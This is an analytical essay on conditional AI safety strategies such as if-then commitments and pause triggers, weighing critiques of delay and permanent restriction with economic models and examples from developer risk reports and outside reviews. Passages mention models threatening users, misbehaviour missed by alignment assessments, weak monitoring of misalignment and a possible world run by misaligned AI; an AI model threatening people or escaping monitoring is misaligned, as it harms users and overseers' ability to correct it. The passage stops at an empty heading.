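# Conditional AI Safety Strategies: The Charge of Endless Delay and the Charge of Permanent Restriction

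## What conditional safety strategies are and why they draw two opposite objections

A conditional AI safety strategy is a plan to take a costly safety measure only if stated evidence of danger appears. The measure might be a pause in training more powerful models, or expensive security around an existing model. Until the evidence appears, development continues. AI companies have published plans of this kind since 2023, governments have put related thresholds into law, and some campaigners want a pause on the same terms. Some critics expect the evidence to come too late, or expect people to ignore it, while others expect the restriction to last longer than it is needed.

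### Why one pause can help or harm

Much of the case for waiting on evidence comes from a dispute about alignment, the work of making an AI system reliably do what its makers intend. In 2023 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, compared the problem to a chess novice trying to spot a grandmaster's bad moves, which is much harder than a grandmaster spotting a novice's. People supervising a system more competent than themselves are in the novice's position, and if its goals conflict with theirs, they may find out too late.

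Nobody knows how hard the problem will turn out to be. The same essay, Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), described optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios without picking one. In late 2025 an Anthropic researcher took up the question again in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. The researcher thinks most current models are pretty well aligned, but takes little comfort from that because people can still read and check what these models do. The hard part would come with systems whose work no human can check, and with models trained on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, where gathering resources and influence helps them succeed. A colleague's scale of difficulty runs from the steam engine through the Apollo programme to P versus NP, a famously hard problem in computer science. The researcher still finds the Apollo level very possible. *We're not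 ready*, an earlier post on pausing, put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI somewhere between 10 and 90 percent.

A long pause in AI development can be a good idea in a hard alignment world, where making advanced AI behave as intended needs far more effort than developers are now making, and a bad idea in an easy one, where it needs little extra effort. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or roughly 0.75 percent. If safe superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would end those deaths, then a year's delay exposes people now alive to a 0.75 percent chance of dying. The delay is worthwhile for them only if the year's safety research cuts the risk of an AI catastrophe by more than 0.75 percentage points. These figures come from Carlsmith's essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the essay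 in a personal capacity.

Now take a hard world where the risk of catastrophe stands at, say, 30 percent and a year of research removes three points of it. Waiting is worth the price four times over. In an easy world where the entire risk is half of one percent, no amount of research could earn back a single year. (The bar drops to about 0.1 points a year for someone who cares only about the survival of civilisation, since that is Carlsmith's rough figure for the yearly risk of some other existential catastrophe. A pause then looks better in both worlds.)

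The best length for a pause depends on the pace of safety research as well as its difficulty. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people now alive and finds that the best delay is short when the starting risk is low and longer when it is high, but short again if research moves so slowly that waiting barely reduces the risk. Anyone setting the length of a pause today must therefore guess both the risk and how fast research will reduce it.

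A conditional strategy is meant to avoid that guess. When Bostrom adds uncertainty about the risk and imperfect safety tests to the model, the best plan changes from a fixed date to a policy that "conditions on evidence", which means launching soon if the tests keep coming back clean and holding off if they don't. Bostrom adds that the tests are useful only if decision-makers are willing and able to let the results change what they do, a condition that both groups of critics doubt will be met.

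### The five parts of an if-then commitment

A conditional strategy usually takes the form of an if-then commitment: if an AI model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay if they are not. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives the standard worked example. The idea predates that paper. Karnofsky credits the term to another paper and dates the first company policies of this type to late 2023. He helped develop the idea that year with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. He also discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president.

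The danger in his example is a model that can stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have that expertise, and very few of them want to use it. A widely available model could give it to anyone who wants to use it. To guard against this, a commitment has to specify what testers measure, what result triggers a response, who judges whether a model has reached that result, what the response is, and how the response ends.

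Karnofsky calls the trigger a "tripwire." A model meets it if it can interactively advise a malicious actor well enough that the person has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. According to his notes, the person probably has a college education, no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months, while a "substantial chance" might mean more than 10 percent. He leaves open how much damage counts as catastrophic. Three months later, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) offered a rough standard for choosing triggers: a nontrivial likelihood of more than $100 billion in damage or a substantial likelihood of more than $10 billion. Karnofsky added that the choice should also account for the harm of delaying useful AI, and that the triggers in company policies left a lot of room for interpretation.

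Measuring whether a model has reached the trigger is harder. The ideal experiment would give novices basic equipment and the model, ask them to build and release a weapon, and compare their success with that of a control group without the model. That would be too dangerous to run. Testers can approximate it with laboratory tasks of similar difficulty on a harmless pathogen, but in 2024 they mostly asked models questions about chemistry and biology. Answering such questions is far easier than guiding a novice through building a weapon, so a model that fails is almost certainly far from the trigger, but passing doesn't show whether a model is close.

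Karnofsky has two answers to this. The first is to build in a buffer by triggering the response when tests suggest the dangerous capability is near. The second is to design the hardest tests anyone could feasibly run, which he calls "limit evals". If a model does well on those, developers have no practical way left to show that it lacks the capability, and they should arguably assume a strong possibility that the model has it.

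The response is strict on paper. The developer may deploy the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice out of it, and may store it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to steal its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. A developer that can't meet these conditions must not deploy or even keep the model, and Karnofsky takes this to mean pausing further development once the warning signs appear. But he allows early voluntary commitments to include an escape clause that lets a company stop complying if a rival outside the scheme is close to building something more capable.

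The commitment itself does not specify who judges. Karnofsky discusses this separately, under enforcement. He notes that two companies' policies involve the board of directors or the wider staff in key decisions. He hopes that qualified outside auditors and regulation will follow, but until they do, the developer judges its own work.

The exit is even less detailed. It consists of the words "until it can implement them", which lift the restriction once a developer has built the safeguards. They don't cover a false alarm or a change in the world outside the model. Karnofsky notes in the appendix that tight enough controls on things like DNA synthesis could make these weapons infeasible even for someone with expert advice. If a government introduced such controls, the danger would shrink but the restriction would remain. The example is therefore fairly precise about the trigger (apart from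 the size of the catastrophe) and the response, and least precise about the judge and the exit, the two parts that critics focus on.

### Companies, governments and campaigners

Part of the appeal of if-then commitments is that people can agree to the same one for different reasons. Karnofsky points out that someone who expects dangerous models soon will see a promise of strong safeguards soon, while someone who thinks they will never arrive will see a promise to run some tests. In practice, the people who use the idea want rather different things from it.

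Companies use conditional strategies to govern themselves. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy that links its models' capabilities to required safeguards. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Most of these commitments remain voluntary, and a company can change its own, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its unilateral commitment to pause.

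A framework also requires no response to a danger for which it has no trigger. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares two models from April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a cyberattack exercise in 2 of 10 attempts. OpenAI rated it "High" under its own framework, added safeguards and set up a trusted-access programme. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the same exercise in 6 of 10 attempts but triggered no requirements under Anthropic's policy, which had no threshold for cyber capabilities. Anthropic restricted the model to selected organisations anyway (Epoch AI, "Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?", June 2026).

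Governments can make a trigger binding, though so far they have often chosen one that is easy to count. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and a 2023 US executive order set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes both thresholds as proxies for capability. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) proposes that states have the power to verify and enforce the commitments developers have already made. *Radical Optionality* proposes a looser conditional strategy that leaves the trigger to be set later. Under it, governments would avoid overregulating now and build up the information and legal authority to regulate competently if the need becomes clear.

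Campaigners use conditional strategies to say what they would support and when. Some ask for a pause only if evaluations show dangerous abilities. Carlsmith argues for "building the brakes", meaning that governments and companies should become able to restrain AI development in case stronger evidence shows they need to. He wants the restraint to work in stages, with standards that a developer can meet before moving to the next stage. Conditional strategies also challenge people who oppose regulation for lack of evidence. Transformer's *What would evidence based AI policy* argued in 2024 that anyone sincere about evidence-based regulation ought to name the concrete evidence that would change their mind.

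### Two critiques as testable claims

Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may end up "entrenching ineffective interventions", and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The report recommends no particular policy. A conditional strategy is one proposed way to handle the dilemma, and critics on each side in effect predict that it will lead to one of these two failures.

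The deferral critique is the claim that a trigger is unlikely to be met, recognised and obeyed in time. A trigger can fail at any of these three steps. The harm may arrive through a capability nobody was measuring, the tests may be ambiguous, or the people in charge may read the results correctly and carry on anyway. If each step has an 80 percent chance of success, assuming the ones before it succeeded, all three succeed about half the time. Missed or ignored triggers support the critique, while cases in which a developer met its trigger and promptly did what it had promised, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5, count against it.

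People who raise this objection include academics who study AI policy and people who want a pause now. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that too high a standard of evidence leads to systematic neglect of some risks, and they cite tobacco and fossil fuels as precedents. *AI pause the case for ASAP* disputes the usual reasons for pausing "at some point, but not yet", including that the models aren't dangerous yet and that better AI could help with safety research during a later pause. Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that governments may lose the ability to restrain AI without being able to tell when they lost it. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* questions whether states would comply, since a conditional pause assumes that they will hold back a technology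 they increasingly associate with survival.

According to the ratchet critique, a restriction, once triggered, is unlikely to be narrowed or lifted when the evidence improves. Testing this requires finding restrictions whose original justification weakened and checking whether they were narrowed or lifted. A restriction that stays in force while the danger persists is little evidence for the critique.

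Matthew Barnett (a different Barnett) holds this view in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*. *AI pause will likely backfire* adds that the mechanisms for enforcing a global pause would raise the risk of permanent tyranny. Bostrom's model favours acting on evidence, but he lists among the dangers of a real pause that it "calcifies into a de facto permaban".

Both critiques can be right about the same policy, because one concerns what happens before a restriction begins and the other concerns what happens afterwards. For example, a government could ignore several clear warnings, ban a whole class of models after an accident, and then never review the ban.

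## When a conditional strategy beats acting now or never acting

Economists have a theory of when to wait for evidence, developed mostly through arguments about land and pollution. Suppose a government can build a resort in a wilderness now, or wait ten years and decide then. Building is permanent. The government doesn't yet know how much people will value the wilderness, but in ten years it will. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that the prospect of learning strengthens the case for waiting. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain future values with the averages of those values make irreversible choices too often, even if the planners are indifferent to risk.

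Suppose, for example, that the resort earns 2 in its first decade and then has an even chance of gaining 10 or losing 8, depending on how much people miss the wilderness. A planner who works with averages values the later period at 1, so building now is worth 3, waiting is worth 1, and the planner builds. But a planner who waits can see which outcome has occurred and build only if it is the good one, so waiting is worth half of 10, or 5, which is more than 3. The option value is 4, the difference between this 5 and the 1 the first planner assigned to waiting. It exists only because the planner expects to learn something. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) shows that option value is never negative and doesn't depend on risk aversion.

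In this example, building now is still right if the first decade's benefits exceed 4, which is the chance of the bad future times the loss in it. The good future doesn't affect the comparison, because a planner who waits can still build and gain the 10.

### When the restriction is also hard to undo

For AI, this looks like an argument for restricting development immediately, because a catastrophe is permanent and a pause can be lifted. The argument weakens if much of the harm from a pause is permanent too. *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2006) describes two irreversibilities that "work in opposite directions". If the news turns out bad, people will regret having allowed pollution that stays in the air for a century, but if it turns out good, they will regret the scrubbers already installed on power company chimneys.

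Some of the harm from an AI pause is always irreversible, since ending the pause on schedule doesn't bring back people who died during a needless delay. According to the ratchet critique, the pause may also last longer than planned. The economist Charles Sims counts "political inflexibility" alongside sunk costs as a reason for a less protective environmental policy, and says that this economic irreversibility often has a larger effect than the irreversibility of the environmental damage.

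Theory alone doesn't settle which effect is stronger. Pindyck's survey of climate models found that in those without catastrophes, the best policy was usually to move slowly, because warming builds up gradually enough for later cuts to make up for the delay. In models with a catastrophe, early and strict action could be best, but only if the likelihood of catastrophe rose steeply with pollution. If the catastrophe was equally likely whatever anyone did, the best policy was to pollute more and enjoy the time left. Likewise, an early restriction on AI is justified only if it would reduce the danger, however frightening that danger is. Pindyck also complained that the catastrophe models mostly assumed their catastrophes instead of inferring them from evidence, which is a fair complaint about much of the AI debate too.

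Pindyck's earlier paper, *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (1998), shows how much the timing of a policy depends on whether it can be reversed. In its numerical example, a regulator who knows how pollution will build up should cut emissions at once. With moderate uncertainty, the regulator should wait until the stock of pollutant passes 6.7 units, and with high uncertainty, until it passes 16.2. But the model assumes that all the policy's costs are sunk, which Pindyck says may be extreme. If the regulator could cheaply drop the policy later, there would be much less reason to wait. So anyone who wants early restrictions on AI has a reason to make them easy to lift.

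### What the models of AI add

All of this assumes that information arrives while the planner waits. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call this independent learning. In dependent learning, only the risky action produces the information. A biologist can study a forest's medicinal plants without anyone cutting it down, but an oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil off the Californian coast. Fisher and Hanemann thought independent learning was more common in environmental decisions, but they granted that dependent learning strengthens the case for some development. Economists who model AI disagree about which kind of learning applies.

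Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which every sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, which would do more damage the more capable the technology has become. If the disaster happens, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back. Society learns about the risk only as time passes, at the same rate however many sectors have switched, and each year without a disaster makes one look less likely.

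The best policy is then to adopt slowly and speed up once the danger looks remote. One example starts with a 20 percent chance that the disaster exists, an average wait of 20 years before it strikes if it exists, and a 50 percent chance that a sector using the technology cannot stop using it. Under the example's updating rule, 20 years without a disaster lower the chance that it exists to about 8 percent, and 40 years lower it to about 3 percent. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology's annual growth rate is 0.6 percentage points higher than the old one's, and almost 60 years if it is 1.8 points higher.

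The more promising technology should spread more slowly because its potential damage also grows faster, and because a short delay takes away only a small part of the long-run gain when growth is rapid. The result reverses in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output. Companies that bear only part of the damage adopt too early, so Acemoglu and Lensman consider taxes and a "regulatory sandbox", which keeps the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough. The sandbox reverses the order of a conditional strategy, since the restriction comes first and evidence of safety ends it.

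Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes the opposite kind of learning. In his two-period model, people can discover harm only by using AI, and wider use makes discovery more likely. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI brings a benefit of 1 per period, does damage of 2 if it is harmful, and has a 60 percent chance of being harmful. Using it for one period loses 0.2 on average. But if it proves safe, which has a 40 percent chance, society gains another 1 in the second period, worth perhaps 0.9 today. The expected value of that later gain is 0.36, which exceeds the 0.2 loss, so even a planner who expects harm should try it.

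This works because adoption in the example is reversible. When adoption is irreversible, Gans finds that a planner who expects AI to be beneficial should slow down, while one who expects harm may still want a small trial. He calls Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption "lab learning" and shows that it never gives a reason to speed up.

Which assumption fits depends on the harm. Laboratory tests can miss effects that appear only when many people change their behaviour. Gans gives the example of a social media algorithm that looks harmless at first but has broader effects on behaviour once it is in use. Widespread use is the natural way to find such problems, and it comes quickly. He notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users two months after its launch, much faster than a 40-year rollout. But nobody should release a model to find out whether it can guide a terrorist through building a weapon.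 For the dangers that if-then commitments mostly address, testing before release is the better way to learn, though a developer still has to build the model to test it.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow both kinds of learning at once. In their model, a regulator caps how far a company may scale up a technology in each period and revises the cap as evidence comes in. They prove that this adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the company privately knows and however much more risk it wants to take than society does. Among policies with that guarantee, it is the only one the regulator would never later have reason to replace. This matters because both critiques predict that people will abandon the original plan. However, the model assumes that the regulator wants what society wants and can enforce the cap, and neither group of critics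 would grant that. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the limits and how to enforce them. They also think the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause looks premature in hindsight.

Waiting for a trigger also delays any safety research that the pause was meant to allow. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares taking a learning period of fixed length early with taking it later. Later is better only if stronger models make safety research more productive and knowledge gained early would have gone out of date. Even then, waiting can leave too much of the earlier danger unaddressed, or make the pause itself too hazardous because riskier models already exist. But the comparison assumes that the pause will happen eventually, whereas the main attraction of a trigger is that the pause may never happen if AI turns out to be easy to make safe.

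### A worked example

Most of these models have a planner who acts on the evidence. Critics of conditional strategies doubt that anyone will, and a simple formula can include that doubt. Let *p* be the chance of a hard world, where disaster follows unless someone restricts AI in time. Let *L* be the loss if nobody does, and *K* the loss from a restriction. Let *q* be the chance that in a hard world the trigger fires and people obey it in time, and *s* the chance that they impose a restriction in an easy world, where it does no good.

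Acting now costs *K* in either world. Never acting costs *pL*. The conditional strategy costs

*p*[(1 − *q*)*L* + *qK*] + (1 − *p*)*sK*.

The part in square brackets is the loss in the hard world, which is *L* if the strategy fails and *K* if it works. The last term is the loss from needless restrictions in the easy world. Throughout the table below, *p* is 0.1 and *L* is 200, in arbitrary units.

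| Case | Acting now | Never acting | Conditional strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good trigger, temporary restriction (*K* = 10, *q* = 0.8, *s* = 0.1) | 10 | 20 | 5.7 |
| Trigger often fails (*q* falls to 0.4) | 10 | 20 | 13.3 |
| Restriction persists (*K* = 30, *q* = 0.8, *s* = 0.1) | 30 | 20 | 9.1 |
| Restriction persists and is often needless (*K* = 30, *q* = 0.8, *s* = 0.6) | 30 | 20 | 22.6 |

Even in the first row, where the conditional strategy wins comfortably, 4 of its 5.7 units come from the 2 percent chance that the world is hard and the trigger fails.

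The deferral critic argues that *q* is too high, because tests may be too ambiguous to set off the trigger, or a company may see it fire and carry on. With the other numbers as in the first row, acting now becomes the better choice once *q* drops below about 0.57. Staying above that threshold is demanding. Three steps that each succeed 80 percent of the time, as in the earlier example, give a *q* of about 0.51, which raises the conditional strategy's expected loss to 11.2 and makes acting now better. Each step would need to succeed about 83 percent of the time for the two strategies to break even.

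The ratchet critic disputes *s* and *K*, arguing that restrictions spread to harmless systems and outlast their purpose. With *K* at 30 and *q* at 0.8, never acting has the lowest loss once *s* exceeds about 0.50. This result requires raising both *s* and *K*. If restrictions persist but people seldom impose them by mistake, the conditional strategy is still best (third row). If needless restrictions are common but do little harm (*s* = 0.6, *K* = 10), the conditional strategy's loss is 10.2, slightly more than the loss from acting now.

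The persistence of restrictions also weakens the case for acting now more than the case for the conditional strategy. An immediate restriction incurs *K* in every scenario, so tripling *K* adds 20 to its expected loss and only 3.4 to the conditional strategy's. The objection that restrictions never end is therefore a stronger argument against an immediate pause than against a trigger.

The two critics can both be right, because they dispute different numbers. With *q* at 0.4, *s* at 0.6 and *K* at 30, the conditional strategy has an expected loss of 29.4, and never acting is best at 20. But if *L* is 1,000 instead of 200, the expected loss is 100 for never acting, 77.4 for the conditional strategy and 30 for acting now, which is the lowest. So showing that a conditional strategy works badly doesn't settle whether to act now or never act, which depends on whether *pL* is larger than *K*.

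A trigger also has to be more likely to bring on a restriction in a hard world than in an easy one. If the two probabilities are the same (*q* = *s*), the conditional strategy amounts to tossing a weighted coin between acting now and never acting. Its expected result then lies between theirs, so it can't beat the better of the two.

### Why the response has to come in time

In the definition of *q*, "in time" means that the trigger fires early enough for the response to be completed before the harm. Suppose tests find a dangerous capability in January, the developer needs eight months to secure the model's weights, and thieves steal them in June. This counts as a failure even though the test worked and the developer kept its promise. Faster AI progress shortens the time between the warning and the harm, but it may do little to speed up a legislature.

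A buffer makes the trigger fire earlier but also causes more false alarms. Suppose a buffer raises *q* from 0.6 to 0.8 and *s* from 0.1 to 0.3. If a restriction causes a loss of 10, the buffer lowers the conditional strategy's expected loss from 9.5 to 7.5. If the restriction persists and causes a loss of 30, the same buffer raises the expected loss from 12.5 to 14.5. An early trigger is therefore harder to justify when nobody can end the restriction, so someone worried about delay also has a reason to care about whether the restriction can be lifted.

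### How far to trust the numbers

The formula is biased toward acting now because it assumes that an immediate restriction always prevents the disaster. If rivals evaded the restriction one time in five, the figure for acting now in the first row would rise from 10 to 14. The formula is biased against never acting because it ignores the chance that a government without a plan might still improvise when trouble came. It also uses the same *K* whether a restriction begins today or in five years, and leaves out any harm that happens before the trigger fires. Finally, it includes only two worlds, neither of which has an accident that is serious but survivable.

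The answer also depends heavily on guesses about *p* and *L*. With the other numbers from the first row, the conditional strategy is best only if the chance of a hard world is between about 0.7 and 19 percent. Below that range, never acting is best, and above it, acting now is best. On these figures, acting now is best across most of the 10 to 90 percent range for AI risk in *We're not ready*. Raising *L* to 1,000 also favors acting now, because the trigger then has to work about 92 percent of the time to beat an immediate restriction. There is more evidence about *q*, *s* and *K* than about *p* and *L*, because developers publish test results, some triggers have already fired, and older restrictions have had decades in which to end.

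## How evidence can fail to settle whether a trigger has been met

A trigger can work only if somebody can tell that a model has met it. When Anthropic adopted its first triggers in 2023, it expected to recognise when models met them, and hoped the evidence would help persuade other companies and governments to act. By February 2026 some of its models had clearly come close to meeting them, but its staff could not say for certain whether they had. Anthropic (2026) called this a "zone of ambiguity", a range in which tests cannot show whether a model's risk is low or high.

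### Biological tests that models now pass

Anthropic's main example is biology, where its models pass most of the tests that its staff can run quickly and easily. A failure would be reassuring, but a pass doesn't show that a model could guide a novice through real laboratory work.

Passing a test for dangerous capabilities can be weak evidence that a model is dangerous. Suppose testers think there is a 20 percent chance that a model is dangerous, and that every dangerous model would pass the test, but so would 90 percent of harmless ones. A pass then raises the chance of danger only to about 22 percent. If just 10 percent of harmless models could pass, it would raise the chance to about 71 percent. The test therefore becomes less useful as harmless models become more knowledgeable and more of them pass, even if the questions stay the same.

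Better evidence has to come from people doing laboratory work. Anthropic supported a large randomised trial in a wet lab, where participants handle real biological materials. The results were inconclusive, which Anthropic attributes largely to the release of more powerful models before the researchers finished.

A slow trial can establish a danger, but it can't give lasting reassurance, because its results describe an older model. If last year's model helped novices a great deal, a stronger one probably will too, but this year's model may help them even if last year's didn't.

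Any trial in which few novices succeed will also give an imprecise result. If each group had 75 people, and six finished the task with the model's help and three without it, the model would appear to double the success rate. But the usual 95 percent confidence interval would run from about half the unaided rate to almost eight times it, so the result would be consistent with a model that hinders people as well as one that would be a serious danger.

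Anthropic switched on stricter safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the biological risk was low. Nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, sounded more certain in an October 2026 reply to a critic, which Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei justified the safeguards by citing "concerning results in bio uplift trials" (uplift is the extra ability a model gives its user) and attempts at misuse that the company had blocked. Those trials may have tested newer models. Amodei was also defending Anthropic's record, and a concerning result does not necessarily settle whether a model has crossed a threshold.

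### A speed-up that might or might not be a doubling

More access to data doesn't always settle whether a trigger has been met. Anthropic also tracks how much AI is speeding up AI research, because a large enough speed-up could make other dangers arrive sooner. The public version of its August 2026 report described a large speed-up, but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the confidential version. Its best guess there was slightly under two times, and it suspected the true figure was lower still, but it considered a figure above two plausible. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the company's own indicators.

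Whether a company has passed a doubling can matter a great deal to a policy, even though a 1.97-fold increase is almost the same as a 2.03-fold one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

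METR had unusually good access for eleven weeks, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with researchers. Most of its team concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a multiple of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them. Brinsa reports that the main benchmark analysis gave 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed moved the estimate between 1.1 and 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. A trigger set at a doubling of the earlier pace would fall inside all three ranges.

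The people closest to the work could not settle it either. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own jobs, but METR treated this as very loose evidence. Faster individual work may not speed up research by the same amount, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait weeks for a training run. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both Anthropic's and METR's researchers were unsure how to put it together. Outsiders have even less evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster.

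### When a finding would halt the assessor's own company

Unclear results leave room for judgement, usually by employees of the company that built the model. Karnofsky, whose 2024 paper supplied the standard bioweapons example, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewriting of its policy. When the company published the new version in February 2026, he described how the old one had affected its risk assessments.

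People at Anthropic generally took the old policy to mean that models past the next thresholds, for biological weapons and for automated AI research, would need protection against state-backed attackers. He saw no plausible way to provide that in time except by pausing, possibly for years, or by restricting models so heavily that the effect would be similar. The company's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of crossing the thresholds within two years. A finding that a model had crossed one could therefore have done the company extreme damage, and he expected little public benefit because competitors would carry on. He felt enormous pressure to declare that the models lacked the capabilities, or that the safeguards were on track. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls, though it is hard for someone under that much pressure to judge.

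The pressure can bias an assessment even if the assessor doesn't lie. If the evidence supports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, an assessor can report a number below 2 in good faith. The wider the range, the more the answer depends on what the assessor wants it to be.

His solution was to remove the automatic consequence. Anthropic now publishes risk reports that are meant to describe the level of risk, without promising to halt at a particular level. He had argued for the change for about a year, so his account is partly a defence of it, but his reasoning is sound as far as it goes, since people probably are more candid when candour won't stop the company. But a conditional strategy needs the company to halt when the trigger is met as well as to assess the risk honestly, and the prospect of halting makes an honest assessment difficult.

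Outside reviewers have less at stake than the developer, and METR reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments in 2026. In March, METR (2026) doubted that Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 was sensitive enough, because it had missed some low-severity misbehaviour. In the full review, METR (2026) based some of its confidence that the risk was low on the model's weeks of public use without a major incident.

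In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. On that evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion. It accepted it because of its own later tests, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field.

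METR's reasoning is sensible, but much of the evidence that reassured it came after the model's release. A developer is supposed to use a trigger to decide what to do before release, when nobody has yet seen weeks of uneventful use.

By August, Anthropic had raised its rating of the catastrophic risk posed by misalignment from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's response, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and much less because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic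 had withheld from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

An assessment that would find "low" risk whether or not the risk was low provides little evidence. The remaining argument is that the model's capabilities are limited, which becomes weaker with each more capable model. The review was fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted the review, but it redacted nothing and the conclusions did not change.

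### Demands for evidence as a way to delay

Ambiguity also gives people who oppose a measure a respectable reason to wait. Casper and colleagues argue that industries have exploited this many times. Tobacco and fossil-fuel interests promoted biased science that cast doubt on the risks of their products, then publicly argued that there wasn't enough evidence to act. S. J. Green, who had run research at British American Tobacco and helped organise its campaign, later called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". Industries used the same tactic over acid rain and the ozone layer.

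Casper and colleagues make the point about AI by printing three unlabelled quotations and inviting readers to guess their sources. One is from a cancer doctor who testified to the US Congress about tobacco in 1965, another from a 1990 paper against climate action, and the third from members of Congress who opposed a Californian AI bill in 2024. The quotations do sound alike, but an honest sceptic and a paid one would say much the same thing, so the resemblance proves little. The historical examples all come from alarms that turned out to be justified, so they can't show how often a demand for more evidence saved people from a needless restriction.

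The argument about bias in the evidence is stronger, because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on how it had happened. Researchers tend to study what they can measure, so they know more about a model's openly prejudiced statements than about its subtler associations. A record of success can also mislead people about the risk of a rare disaster. The space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before the one that destroyed it, and that record helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings.

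Casper and colleagues also point to who does the research. AI researchers are mostly English-speaking men from a few countries who tend to gain from new technology. One analysis of 100 influential machine learning papers found far more concern with performance than with users' rights or ethical principles. Companies that regulation would affect do much of the research, and most computer science academics in one study had at some point taken money from large technology companies or worked for them.

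Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They argue that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but that it is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because process rules produce the missing evidence.

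They propose 15 such rules and institutions, none of which prohibits a model. Governments would set up AI institutes and require developers to register their most advanced systems. Developers would document what each system is for, how much computing power they use, how they protect it and how they could shut it down. They would assess the risks, commission independent assessments, publish plans to reduce the risks, monitor systems after release and report incidents. The remaining proposals would give the public and regulators access to these documents, empower courts to compare developers' documents, put labels on AI-generated content and protect whistleblowers.

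As of February 2025, the EU had adopted or proposed 14 of the 15 measures, at least in part. China had 10, South Korea 8, Brazil 6, Canada 5, the United States 3 and the United Kingdom 1. Four of Canada's measures and two of the United States' were only proposals. No country let courts make the comparison, and none fully required independent risk assessments. California and New York have since begun to require published safety frameworks, so the United States figure is out of date.

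Without rules like these, a company has a reason not to look closely for flaws. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a possible flaw could later help sway a jury. Mandatory documentation would make it harder for companies to remain ignorant of flaws. Casper and colleagues admit that process rules might lead to heavier ones, but they say this would happen only if the evidence persuaded policymakers. Someone who holds the ratchet critique would ask whether evidence could also persuade policymakers to remove the rules.

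### Where the two sides agree

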